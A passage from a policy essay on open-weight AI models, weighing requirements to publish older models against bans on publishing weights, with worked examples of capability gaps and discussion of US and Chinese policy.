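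The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the publication of training methods. Published weights cause a similar problem because people outside the agreement could continue training from them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists Amodei's principles, which accordingly include testing how well companies protect their weights and algorithmic secrets. A release requirement would make companies publish these weights and secrets.

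Countries could partly resolve the conflict by requiring developers to publish the weights and methods of models below a set capability level, and to keep those of more capable models secret from everyone but inspectors. This would preserve open models for ordinary uses, but whoever set the level would hold significant power, and publishing models just below it would help others approach it.

### Publishing older models while the frontier slows

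A requirement to publish older models is more useful when the frontier advances slowly. Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year on a capability index, the best open models are 4 points behind, and companies must publish their models after six months. Each model is then 6 points behind the frontier when it is published, 2 points worse than the best open model. If everyone slows to 6 points a year and open models stay 4 points behind, a six-month-old model is only 3 points behind the frontier, so its release gives the public a model 1 point better than any other open one.

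Developers could also tolerate the duty more easily, because their models would stay useful for longer. In the earlier example, doubling a model's useful life to 24 months would cut the delay the developer needs to break even from 5.6 months to 3.2, if monthly income stayed the same. Evaluators would have more time to study each model, and defenders more time to prepare, before the next one arrived.

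Combining an open-source requirement with a slowdown works less well if only the leaders slow down, since open developers may catch up before the leaders have to publish anything. The combination also makes each release more dangerous, because the published model would be close to the frontier. A regulator would still need the power to delay particular releases.

### What a ban on open weights would take

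The opposite of a release requirement is a ban on publishing weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled they would rein in open models. The United States was considering sanctions on Chinese developers, and China was considering export restrictions. Yet the Atlantic Council reported that President Xi Jinping had praised open-source AI as a "historic opportunity" only a week earlier.

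A government could stop its own leading laboratories from publishing more easily than it could stop other developers, because there are few of them and it knows where they are. But most of the strongest open models come from China, so an American ban would leave the market for open models to foreign developers. According to Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development is unlikely to slow China.

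Banning businesses from using foreign open models is also feasible, since regulators can audit companies and order cloud providers to stop hosting the models. Anthropic opposes such a ban because criminals would ignore it and it would shield American AI companies from competition. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) predicts that a ban would provoke retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, and compares it with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. However, supporters of a ban reasonably worry about dependence. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) argues that China gives weights away to sell the technology around them.

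Stopping private use would take far more enforcement. Krikorian points out that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. A government would have to block foreign copies as well as domestic ones, and police personal computers in the way Howard warned about.

American export controls are a discouraging precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration told officials in May not to enforce the rule. Gomes notes that open models have since surpassed the capabilities regulators had tried to restrict.

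Governments could more realistically prevent the publication of future frontier models, because training them takes large data centres that inspectors can find. The United States and China would both have to take part, so a ban on publication would need much the same agreement as a pause.

Anthropic favours compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that the tests would have to be global. They could act as a partial ban on open models, which would have to pass without the safeguards that closed models can rely on.
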